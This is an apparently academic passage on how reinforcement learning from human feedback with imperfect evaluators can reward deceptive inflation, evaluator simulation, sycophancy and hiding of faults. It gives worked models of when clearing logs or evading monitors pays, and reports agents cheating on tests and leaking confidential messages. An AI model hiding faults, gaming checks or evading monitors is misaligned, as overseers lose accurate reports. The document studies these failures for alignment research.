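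Emmons told Filan that he saw overjustification as a drawback of caution rather than a new danger. An evaluator who wants proof of good work has to accept that producing it may require some sacrifice. He also found overjustification encouraging, because the training that rewards misleading the evaluator also rewards informing the evaluator about work that went well.

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds in a simulation, with p fixed at 0.5. They fitted a reward model to the choice probabilities of an artificial evaluator and calculated the best policy under it. The CUDA results matched the formula everywhere. In the NumPy example, the agent used verbose logging in four settings where the formula predicted that it would stop. Because the artificial evaluator followed the model's rules exactly, these results support the derivation but provide little evidence about how real raters judge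 a log.

### Right and wrong answers

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the two errors reduce to false positives and false negatives. Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and suppose that the evaluator either accepts an answer (an estimate of 1) or rejects it (an estimate of 0). The overestimation error is then 1 for a false positive and 0 for every other answer, while the underestimation error is 1 for a false negative. If a share p of the answers is right, f is the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate, the averages are

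$$\bar E^+ = (1-p)f, \qquad \bar E^- = pn$$

The apparent value is the share of answers the evaluator accepts. It equals f + Jp, the average reward from a noisy checker. As long as J is positive, a policy that gets worse can look better only if f rises or n falls, and random errors alone can't cause either change.

Suppose an evaluator accepts 20% of wrong answers (f) and rejects 20% of right ones (n). If a policy is right half the time, the evaluator accepts 50% of its answers. After more training, the policy is right only 40% of the time, but its wrong answers have become more convincing, raising f to 40%. The evaluator now accepts 56% of its answers. Average overestimation has risen from 0.10 to 0.24, so this is deceptive inflation.

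By the formal definition, it is also overjustification. Average underestimation has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08 because there are fewer right answers to reject, but the evaluator still rejects one in five of them. The same thing happens in the NumPy example at 90% trust, where the agent that stops after Python meets both definitions without doing anything to justify itself. A drop in average underestimation therefore doesn't show that a policy has become more informative. For right-or-wrong answers, the false-negative rate is a better guide.

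### What counts as deception

The definition of deceptive inflation does not require the agent to intend anything or to have any idea of what the evaluator believes. Emmons said in the interview that this was deliberate. An agent meets the definition if it stumbles on the command that discards error messages and training reinforces its use because the marks improve. Researchers can therefore test for deceptive inflation without knowing anything about the agent's internal workings, but the definition also covers cases that few people would call deception. For example, a robot might open a refrigerator door and an evaluator might conclude, for no good reason, that it has cleaned the house. Emmons answered that the definition fits ordinary usage best when applied to the product of an optimisation process, which has selected the behaviour because it earns better marks.

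The choice of reference policy also matters. Filan pointed out that the truly best policy might tell the evaluator a lot, so a policy that tells the evaluator less could count as deceptive by comparison. The researchers had considered letting users of the definition choose any reference policy, but decided that this gave users too much freedom to choose a misleading one.

A policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation even when it is better than the reference policy and the evaluator's belief about it is well founded. Suppose the reference policy does a simple job worth 4 points in full view, while a second policy does a harder job out of sight, which turns out to be worth 10 points or nothing with equal probability. An evaluator who knows these odds estimates 5, which is correct on average. The evaluator overestimates the second policy by 5 points half the time, so its average overestimation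 is 2.5, against zero for the reference. Because the second policy also looks better, at 5 against 4, it meets the definition. This can't happen when the reference is truly the best policy and the evaluator's estimates are right on average, because no policy could then look better than the reference.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The model assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay the same when the policy changes. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal evaluator who knows exactly which policy produced the log and reasons perfectly about the probabilities. For this evaluator, average overestimation and average underestimation are always equal, so apparent value equals true value. The evaluator wouldn't need a log, since it could work out the average return from the policy alone.

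In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tried the installation and hid its errors would be 100% sure that any log without a CUDA message came from a hidden failure. Hiding errors would then no longer benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because raters judge outputs while the policy is still changing, so they would have to update their beliefs at every step.

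Emmons and Filan discussed what an evaluator should believe instead. An agent that faces a very suspicious evaluator will keep proving its innocence, while one that faces a trusting evaluator may learn to deceive, so either belief can lead to behaviour that contradicts it. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered choosing how the evaluator forms beliefs to get the best behaviour out of training. In the CUDA example with even odds, any suspicion above 83% would work. But the right level depends on the task, and no level works for the risky installation. Another option is to tell the training system what the evaluator believes, although the feedback may still fit several return functions.

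An assistant with good aims may still obstruct the evaluator's view. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the human it works for. They call an action interfering if another action would have had the same effects and given the human more information. The assistant sometimes has to interfere to signal something that only it knows, to learn the human's preferences from their choices, or to simplify a decision for someone who makes more mistakes when given all the information. Interference leaves a human who knows the assistant's policy less certain but not misled, so the paper does not call it deception.

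### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires each trajectory to produce one fixed observation. Without this, the proof's accounting still holds, but RLHF may no longer maximise apparent value. Suppose one trajectory produces a log that looks worth 20 points one time in ten and worth nothing otherwise, while a second always looks worth 1. The first has the higher average estimate, 2 against 1. But with β at 1, an evaluator who compares one log from each prefers the first only about 34% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices would wrongly rank the second trajectory higher, so the policy it favours might have neither the highest true value nor the highest apparent value.

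The learned return function must also be able to score whole trajectories. A reward model that sums separate scores for each state may be unable to represent the evaluator's estimates exactly. Emmons suggested that this limitation could sometimes help, because the model might learn what the evaluator liked in a trajectory without also rewarding the display that came with it.

The theorem compares optimal policies, which real training seldom reaches. But the proof uses only the fact that one policy looks better than another and is worse, so it applies to any two such policies, including two versions saved during the same training run. If apparent value rises between them and true value falls, the later version shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the earlier one. If both values rise, the theorem doesn't apply, even if overestimation also increases.

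The best available policy can also look better than it is. Lang and colleagues show this with four possible outcomes, here given illustrative values of 10, 8, 2 and 0. The evaluator can't tell 10 from 8 or 2 from 0, so it estimates 9 for the first pair and 1 for the second. One action produces 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so it is worth 5 on average and looks worth 5. Another always produces 8 but looks worth 9. RLHF selects the second action because it looks better. It is also the best choice, so overestimating it by 1 point does no harm.

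Training can also lose true value when the evaluator underrates the selected policy. Suppose the evaluator can't tell an excellent outcome from a disastrous one. RLHF may then avoid both, giving up the excellent outcome for a modest one that the evaluator underrates. We therefore can't tell how much true value training has lost just from how much the evaluator overrates the policy.

An agent can also learn to hide something that wasn't its fault. In another of the paper's examples, simplified here, an episode starts by chance in a bad state worth −10 or in a good one worth 1, and the evaluator can't tell them apart. From the bad state, the agent can pass through the good one and earn 1 point, but the extra step reveals the bad start, so the evaluator correctly estimates the return at −9. If the agent goes straight to the end, the return is −10, but the episode looks just like one that began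 in the good state. An evaluator who considers both starts equally likely estimates −4.5. Since that estimate is higher than −9, RLHF teaches the agent to skip the good state, which hides the bad start but loses a point.

A rater can have all the information and still be unable to judge an output, as when the complete program is on the screen but the rater cannot follow it. Emmons said that the authors had this in mind too, and that a conclusion a person has no time to work out is in some ways like a fact the person cannot see. The paper does not prove anything about such cases. *RLHS* (2025) argues more broadly that misalignment in RLHF comes from human uncertainty, including uncertainty about what an output will lead to later.

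The failure doesn't depend on how the evaluator turns estimates into choices. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which no rule for choosing between observations would work. Suppose one action always produces a mediocre result worth 5. Another produces an excellent result worth 10 nine times out of ten and a visible failure worth 0 otherwise, for an average of 9. The mediocre and excellent results look the same to the evaluator. If the evaluator scores them above visible failure, the mediocre action gets the higher average score because it never fails visibly. If the evaluator scores visible failure higher, an agent that can fail on purpose will do so. So no way of scoring what the evaluator sees would make RLHF select the second action, even though it is worth more on average.

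## When predicting the evaluator beats telling the truth

The software agent in Lang's examples scores higher by controlling what reaches the log. A model that only answers questions has no log to control, but it can still benefit from an evaluator's mistakes by giving the answers the evaluator believes.

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty and gets 100 labels wrong. A model earns a point whenever its verdict matches the label. If the errors are random, a model that always gives the true verdict matches 900 labels. No model can reliably do better on new programs, because nothing about a program indicates whether its label is wrong. A large network could memorise the wrong labels it has seen, but that wouldn't help it with new programs.

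Suppose that 100 of the programs contain a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in the wrong order. The engineer passes all of these and labels the rest correctly. The truthful model still matches 900 labels, but a model that has learned what the engineer overlooks matches all 1,000. The engineer's error rate is 10% in both cases, but only the second case rewards a model more for predicting the engineer's labels than for judging the programs correctly.

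Most real errors lie somewhere in between. Let s be the share of questions that belong to some recognisable kind, and let e be the share of labels that are wrong within that kind, with no errors elsewhere. A truthful model matches 1 − se of the labels. A model that gives the wrong answer to every question of that kind, and the true answer to all others, matches 1 − s(1 − e). Its advantage is

$$s(2e - 1)$$

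which is positive only if more than half of the labels within the kind are wrong. In each row below, 10% of all labels are wrong.

| Share of questions of the kind | Labels wrong within the kind | Truthful model's matches | Best possible matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 12.5% | 80% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

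The last column assumes that the model can't predict which labels within the kind are wrong. In the second row, the kind might be long faulty programs, 40% of which the engineer passes. If the engineer's errors look random to the model, telling the truth scores as well as any other strategy. But the engineer might pass exactly those programs whose comments claim the code has been tested. A model that uses the comments to predict the labels can then match every one. Whether the same labels favour truth or imitation therefore depends on which patterns the model can detect.

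A model can also learn an evaluator's error before the error changes any of the model's verdicts. In ordinary supervised learning, the model gives each answer a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. In the second row, a model that puts 90% on the true verdict everywhere has an average penalty of 0.33. A model that puts 60% on the true verdict for long faulty programs and nearly 100% elsewhere has an average penalty of only 0.17. Both models still give the true verdict the higher probability. If the second model always gives its most probable answer, the error won't appear in its verdicts, but if it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, it will pass 40% of the long faulty programs, as the engineer does.

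### Raters' errors and the simulated human

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a general version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Item 20 describes human raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their answers therefore predicts their errors too, and a system that learns accurately from their feedback gets a distorted account of what they want. Yudkowsky adds that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them.

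The claim about prediction is statistically sound, at least for errors that a model can recognise and that outnumber the correct labels in cases of the same kind. The conclusion about lethality also requires that training find the best predictor, or something close to it, and that a powerful system then search hard for whatever that predictor rates highly.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault, using defences too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. A predictor that correctly foresees a misleading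 video must in some sense represent the tampering that produces it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such facts when nobody can check them.

An obvious first attempt is to train a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the training answers, but only for scenes simple enough for them to judge. This training could produce a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's information into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the plan and the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every scene that people understand. But if a plan removes the diamond and fools people into thinking it is safe, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers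 that it is safe.

If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the simulator can reproduce it and the translator can't, so training favors the simulator. If they never make one, both reporters get the same score, so the score can't determine which one training produces.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered getting labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. One person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer who checks only three others will notice nothing, so a reporter that simulates this viewer will answer incorrectly and score worse than the translator. But a reporter that simulates a viewer thorough enough to check all hundred would match the operator's labels and still miss any tampering beyond human understanding.

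A preference for simple models doesn't reliably favour the translator either. The report gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI represents the grid as cells, while people think in terms of objects, which are particular patterns of cells. The translator has to contain the whole pattern for every object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow, and these grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be simpler than the translator.

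Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered mistakes in the labels the easier part of the problem. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another one is better, use a second AI to point out possible mistakes, or recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. The tolerable error rate depends partly on how many examples the reporter needs to learn. If it needs 10,000, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be safe, but if it needs a billion, the tolerable rate may be around one in a billion. All this assumes that training with perfect labels already favours the translator. The researchers found counterexamples to each of the simple methods they tried for achieving that.

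### Learnable mistakes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the argument as theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. For an agent with enough information and an accurate enough picture of the world, honest and truthful answers are the same.

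In their model, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. The term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator may be a machine. Let Y be the fact in question, E the evaluator's verdict on it, and x everything the agent can observe. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, under some conditions that occur in training,

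$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

The left side is the evaluator's most likely verdict, given what the agent can observe, and the right side is the answer most likely to be true. If a question has two possible answers, the two sides differ when the evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right, which is the same threshold as in the table.

Many systematic errors are therefore not learnable in this sense. The engineer who passes 40% of long faulty programs errs systematically, but the error is learnable only for an agent that can tell which 40% will pass. If the lapses depend on the engineer's mood, they are noise to an agent that knows nothing about that mood. Purely random flips, however, meet the definition if they affect more than half of the labels, that is, if J is negative.

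According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator. In the proof, when the best guess about the truth differs from the best guess about the evaluator's judgment, answering with the guess about the evaluator earns more reward on average. A robustly capable agent always chooses the answer with the highest expected reward, so it gives that answer even though it believes something else.

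The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the agent is robustly capable, meaning that its policy earns the highest possible training reward under every condition considered. An honest agent loses reward wherever the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, so it can't be robustly capable. The theorem identifies which agents are optimal, but it doesn't show that ordinary training reaches the optimum. A network that is good at programming but slightly imperfect at predicting the engineer could still be honest.

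The proof must also show that the agent knows the evaluator is mistaken, since an agent that shares the mistake is wrong without being dishonest. To show this, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem that an agent able to adapt almost optimally to every change in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment. The theorem covers almost all settings in which the best answer changes with the circumstances and the agent's answer affects only its reward. It doesn't cover cases where an answer is so persuasive that it changes the evaluator's verdict.

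The paper gives the example of an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer marks all code with race conditions in the training set as correct, Theorem 5.1 applies, and an optimal agent does the same. But its behaviour on the training set doesn't show what else it has learned. An agent that reports every fault except race conditions would also get full reward, and it might later report another kind of fault that the engineer always misses. Only an agent that remains optimal by the engineer's standards under unfamiliar conditions would have to copy that mistake too. We can assume such an agent in the theorem, but whether training produces one is an empirical question.

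Theorem 5.2 covers training without mistakes. Suppose the engineer labels only code that is easy to check and gets every label right. The agent then meets code written to hide subtle faults that the engineer would miss. Judging whether the code is correct and predicting the engineer's opinion earned the same reward throughout training, but they now lead to different answers. Under the theorem, a training method that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training data may produce the evaluation simulator.

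"May" here does not indicate how likely this is. Networks learn some solutions more readily than others, so real training methods could favour either the truthful agent or the one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem shows that rewarding behaviour alone cannot guarantee a truthful agent. It applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. Removing every error from the training labels would therefore remove the active pressure towards simulation, but it would not determine how the agent answers questions that the evaluator would get wrong.

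### Evidence from label noise

Networks trained on badly labelled data often succeed, though they might be expected to fail if training so readily favoured a model of the labeller. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. On average, 11 of every 101 labels were right, against 10 for each wrong digit. The best network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network exceeded 85% with ten random labels for every clean one.

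Larger networks tended to tolerate the noise better. With 100 random labels per clean one, a perceptron, the simplest network in the test, reached only about 40% accuracy on the digits. Training also needed more data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels per clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Rolnick and colleagues explain that the wrong labels roughly cancel in each update and leave a small signal from the right ones, much as random reward errors do in reinforcement learning.

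Zack Davis uses this result as an objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI alignment between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, an optimist. Doomimir predicts that because raters make mistakes, training will push a model towards modelling the process that rewards it. Simplicia accepts that this is plausible as philosophy but cites the experiments with digits. She asks why biased human ratings would cause a catastrophe rather than a small drop in performance, if a network learns well as long as the right label is slightly more common than any wrong one.

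Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the favoured wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. This fits the definition of a learnable mistake. As long as the right label remains the most common, the best guess about the label is also the best guess about the truth, so a wrong answer would not improve the network's expected score.

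The experiments also didn't test the kind of error that matters most here, where whether a label is wrong depends on the image itself. Their wrong labels could depend only on which digit the image showed. If 15% of handwritten 1s have a long stroke at the top and annotators label all of these as 7s, then 85% of the labels for 1s are right, which is well above the threshold. But a network can detect the stroke, so to match the labels it has to learn the annotators' mistake.

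A small drop in average accuracy can also cause great damage when an AI searches for options that the model approves. Suppose the vault's AI considers 10,000 plans, only one of which keeps the diamond safe, and the reporter judges 99.9% of them correctly. The reporter approves the good plan and about ten bad ones. If the AI picks an approved plan at random, it loses the diamond about ten times out of eleven. Label-noise experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test images, so they don't address this part of Yudkowsky's argument.

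Simplicia's objection still has some force. In the comments on the dialogue, a reader answered it by quoting Yudkowsky's item 20. Davis replied with a distinction that Christiano had drawn in 2015 between a system that predicts how a person would label a video and one that interprets the video much as a person does. The first system might answer "apple" if shown a video of a text that offers $100 for that label. Davis agreed that it would be bad to end up with the first kind of system without knowing it. But he argued that the likelihood of this depends on how machine learning generalises and how people build each AI, so an argument about perfect learning can't settle it.

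### Which of a teacher's errors a student copies

One way to investigate that question is to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues (2023) did this with language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and found that the strong student often outperforms its weak teacher, which it can do only by disagreeing with some of the teacher's wrong labels. To the researchers' surprise, the largest students also copied the teacher's mistakes less than smaller students did. If greater capability mainly helped a model to simulate its teacher, the largest students should have copied those mistakes more.

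It is hard to determine how much of the remaining error comes from copying the teacher. A student and its teacher may both fail on a question because it is difficult, and the student might have failed even with perfect labels. Larger students make fewer such mistakes, which by itself would lower their agreement with the teacher's errors. Comparing the student with the same model trained on true labels separates copying from difficulty more cleanly. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews this work and notes a persistent accuracy gap between students with weak teachers and students with true labels.

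Burns and colleagues conclude that the structure of a teacher's errors, as well as the accuracy of its labels, plays a major role in what a student learns. Their student was a simple classifier trained on a strong model's internal features. In one version of the experiment, the teacher used only some of those features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. In another, the errors were random noise, which the student could not predict. A third version mixed the two. The student fitted the errors heavily when it could easily predict them.

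The encouraging results are limited evidence about human feedback, because human mistakes could be easier to predict than a small language model's. A small model's mistakes come from its limited capacity, and a large model may have no simple way to represent them. By contrast, language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people express their misconceptions, though the same text also teaches them a good deal about what is true.

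Theoretical work suggests that a student needs some advantage beyond the labels to correct its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three such advantages in simple mathematical models. First, the student may have more regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting accidents in its data. A teacher with too little regularisation passes those accidents on in its labels, and the student can smooth them out. Second, the student's form of regularisation may suit the task better. Third, the student can learn a task's easy features from the teacher and use its own broader pretraining for harder features that the teacher can't capture.

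None of these advantages removes every systematic error. According to the theory reviewed in *Trust Functions*, students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data lets them correct those mistakes. Roughly, the mislabelled examples must be similar enough to correctly labelled ones for the student to carry the right answer over. If the engineer in the first example misses every race condition, the student has no correctly labelled one to learn from and would need to recognise them as faults from its other knowledge.

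*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses simplicity to explain why models correct some errors and copy others. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple patterns first. If the intended behaviour alone explains the feedback more simply than the behaviour plus all its exceptions, the model may ignore the exceptions. In support, the paper cites a further experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which students recovered more of the truth if they first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. This may have made the relevant concept easier to learn.

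An idealised learner looks for the shortest description of its data. If 10% of the engineer's labels are wrong, a description that gives the correct answers and treats the errors as random needs about 0.47 bits per label to record where the errors occur. A description that includes the rule about race conditions doesn't need those bits, so a rule that takes 200 bits to describe makes the total shorter after about 430 labels. A more complicated rule needs more labels to do this, and a rule that the model already learned in pretraining needs fewer. Real training doesn't minimise description length exactly, but the calculation shows why a few hundred labels and a few million could produce different models from the same evaluator.

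Harris and colleagues describe sycophancy as an error that models readily learn, because a very simple rule, agreeing with the user, accounts for much of the feedback. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers to political questions, each written from one of four partisan viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. The opposing slants didn't cancel out into balanced answers. A model judge scored the original model at 82.0% for even-handedness and the fine-tuned one at 49.8%, although describing the slant in each training prompt recovered part of the loss. The exact figures may be unreliable because the judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training answers.

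## When a systematic error starts to reward concealment

A model that repeats its evaluator's mistaken answers has nothing to cover up, because the evaluator agrees with it. But when an agent carries out a task, some of its mistakes would lower its reward if the evaluator saw them. Training such an agent against an evaluator with a blind spot can make its remaining faults harder to see, make careful work rarer, and make the agent more likely to remove the traces of a fault. Only the removal of traces is concealment, although people often describe all three effects as an AI learning to hide its mistakes.

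### One agent through ten rounds of training

Suppose an agent writes scripts that copy customer records from an old database to a new one. The evaluator never looks at the records. It reads the log of each run and gives 0 points if the log contains an error message and 1 point if it doesn't. It also takes off 0.2 points when a script is slow.

Careful scripts check every date, which makes them slow, so they earn 0.8. Some scripts skip the check and copy dates wrongly. This leaves no trace in the log, so they earn 1. Other scripts lose records, which triggers an error message, so they earn 0. One in a hundred of these scripts happens to clear the log before it finishes, so it earns 1.

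If each round of training doubles the frequency of an output relative to one that scores one point lower, the same doubling takes five rounds when the gap is 0.2 points.

| Script | Reward | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 60.0% | 72.8% | 59.2% |
| Wrong dates, clean log | 1 | 10.0% | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Lost records, error in log | 0 | 29.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
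| Lost records, log cleared | 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Average reward | | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The average reward rises throughout, while the share of careful scripts rises at first and then falls.

Punishing visible faults filters out the scripts that show them, so the share of faulty scripts with a clean log rose from 26% to 92% in five rounds. This filtering doesn't damage the records by itself. If careful scripts earned a full point and no script cleared its log, faulty scripts, which write wrong dates, would still make up 15% of the total after five rounds, down from 40%.

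However, filtering makes the log a worse guide to how many scripts have wrong dates. Before training, there was one script with wrong dates for every three with an error message. After five rounds of filtering alone, there would be almost eleven scripts with wrong dates for every one with an error message. Errors would appear in 1.3% of the logs, so a reviewer who relied on the old ratio would expect wrong dates in about 0.4% of the scripts, rather than the actual 14%.

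In the full example, scripts with wrong dates also displace careful ones, because skipping the check earns 0.2 points more. For every six careful scripts, there is one with wrong dates at the start, two after five rounds and four after ten. This stops if the evaluator no longer marks down slow scripts. The agent isn't hiding anything, since the wrong dates would never have appeared in the log.

Among scripts that lose records, the share that also clear the log rises from 1% to 24% after five rounds and 91% after ten. Clearing the log doesn't recover the records and only hides the loss from the evaluator. Scripts that do both remain rare overall because the agent mostly learns not to lose records. But if the old database were so badly damaged that 30% of scripts lost records whatever the agent did, 27% of all scripts would lose records and clear the log after ten rounds. Concealment is therefore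 likely to matter most on tasks that the agent can't do properly.

Displacement and concealment can be hard to tell apart in real training. In one task in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), the reward depended on an agent's reports about a repair. Training raised the reported score almost to its maximum, while the repair itself got worse and profitable rule violations became more common. Because the agent's reports and its work both changed, a single score can't separate the two effects.

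### Fixing, reporting or hiding a fault

An agent that has made a mistake can fix it, report it or hide it. Let a flawless output be worth 1 point, and let four deductions describe the evaluator and the task. Fixing the fault costs k, for example in time. Admitting it costs a. Hiding it costs h, including the risk of getting caught. A suspicious evaluator also takes s points off every output whose log mentions no fault. Since a fixed fault and a hidden one leave the same clean log, the suspicion applies to both:

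$$R_{\text{fix}} = 1 - s - k, \qquad R_{\text{report}} = 1 - a, \qquad R_{\text{hide}} = 1 - s - h$$

Hiding earns the most when

$$h < k \quad\text{and}\quad s + h < a$$

Suppose an unfixed fault does 0.6 points of damage and the evaluator scores admitted faults accurately, so a is 0.6. Let k be 0.3, and let s and h both be 0.1. Hiding then earns 0.8, fixing 0.6 and reporting 0.4. This result depends on five conditions, which the table removes one at a time.

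| Change | Fix | Report | Hide | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Hiding |
| The evaluator treats every clean log as a hidden fault (s = 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Reporting |
| The agent can't alter the log | 0.6 | 0.4 | Impossible | Fixing |
| Fixing is cheaper than hiding (k = 0.05) | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Fixing |
| Admitting a fault costs no more than silence (a = 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Reporting |
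| The agent never happens to hide a fault | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8, but never earned | Fixing |

A systematic error usually rewards concealment only when the evaluator overrates what it can't see. With s at 0.1, the evaluator overrates a hidden fault by 0.5 points before any cost of hiding. Raising s to 0.6 removes the overrating and makes reporting the better choice, unless the evaluator punishes admissions more harshly than the damage deserves. With a at 0.9, for example, reporting earns only 0.1 and hiding earns 0.3, so hiding is still the better choice even though the evaluator no longer overrates hidden faults.

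The policy must also be able to hide the fault. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that agents have far more opportunity to do this than chatbots. An agent chooses which tools and channels it uses, where its actions leave a record and whether it puts its reasoning into words. An agent that writes its own summary can hide a fault by leaving it out, without deleting anything.

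How much reward an agent loses by hiding a fault depends partly on monitoring. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If the monitor catches hidden faults with probability d and then deducts c points, an agent loses dc points on average for each fault it hides. With a 1-point deduction and no other losses from hiding, the agent does better by hiding a fault than by fixing it if the monitor catches fewer than 30% of hidden faults. With a 3-point deduction, that figure falls to 10%.

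Baum warns that more training can also make an agent better at evading the monitor, so a deduction that is large enough at first may later be too small. If the detection rate falls from 15% to 5% under a 3-point deduction, the expected penalty for hiding falls from 0.45 to 0.15 points, and hiding once again earns more reward than fixing.

Baum and colleagues use the term "goal pressure" for how much more training rewards success than stopping or honestly reporting that the task is impossible. Their example is an email agent that has to keep messages confidential while it negotiates a deal. If the negotiation stalls, forwarding a private message could rescue it. An agent that forwards messages when nobody will notice gets the reward for closing the deal, which an agent that always keeps confidences loses. Higher goal pressure makes this difference in reward larger.

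*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests how much permission to report can matter. Seven existing models worked on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of them cheated to pass the test, in 88% of the relevant episodes. When the researchers added one sentence saying whether the test or the specification took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. The researchers changed an instruction, not a reward, so the result is only indirect evidence about training.

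Leniency towards admitted faults has a drawback. In the table, once admitting a fault costs only 0.1, reporting earns 0.9 and fixing earns 0.6, so the agent has no reason to fix anything. For training to rank fixing above reporting and reporting above hiding, the deduction for an admitted fault must satisfy

$$s + k < a < s + h$$

If hiding a fault takes the agent less effort than fixing it, an evaluator can stop the agent from hiding faults by penalizing admitted ones lightly, but it can't also get the agent to fix them.

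Finally, the policy must sometimes hide a fault by chance, or there is nothing to reinforce. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has about a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128,000, the number of outputs in one of the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues. If it occurs once in ten million, the chance is 1.3%. A single occurrence reinforces the behaviour only slightly, and as their experiments with trigger phrases showed, a rare behaviour may lose out before it spreads.

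It is hard to confirm that a policy never hides faults. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* reports that, after training, profitable violations appeared on tasks where the original model had shown none. But the violation rate in each setting came from 48 attempts, and a sample of that size would miss a behaviour with a true rate of 2% about 38% of the time. Some of the violations that seemed new may have been present before training.

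### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed how a suspicious audience can make silence unprofitable. Grossman studied sellers who know the quality of their products, and Milgrom analysed a similar problem. In the simplest version, a seller can prove a product's quality or stay silent, but can't lie about it.

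Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A buyer who infers nothing from a seller's silence values an undescribed product at 50, so every seller with a product above 50 offers proof. Once buyers realise this, they value the remaining products at 25, so every seller above 25 has a reason to offer proof too. The value buyers place on products without proof keeps halving until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain from proof. Economists call this process unravelling.

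The same reasoning applies to faults of different sizes. If the evaluator takes a clean log to mean that a script has lost thousands of records, an agent that lost three does better by reporting the loss. The next smallest losses then also become worth reporting. Sellers in the economic models work this out by reasoning about buyers, but a policy doesn't need to, because training makes reports of small faults more common if they earn more than silence.

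Unravelling depends on the buyer's inference, which a fixed checker doesn't make. It gives a clean log the same score no matter how often the policy hides faults. A human evaluator may also be too trusting. In the software-installation example by Lang and colleagues, hiding errors benefited the policy until the evaluator's suspicion reached 83%.

The buyer must also know that the seller has something to disclose. Suppose a quarter of sellers don't know the quality of their own products, and buyers can't tell which. Unravelling then stops at 33. Half of the silent sellers are uninformed and have products worth 50 on average, while the other half are hiding the quality of products worth 17 on average, so buyers value a silent seller's product at 33. Informed sellers with products worth less than that can pass for uninformed ones. In the same way, an agent can benefit from silence if the evaluator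 thinks it may not have noticed its own mistake.

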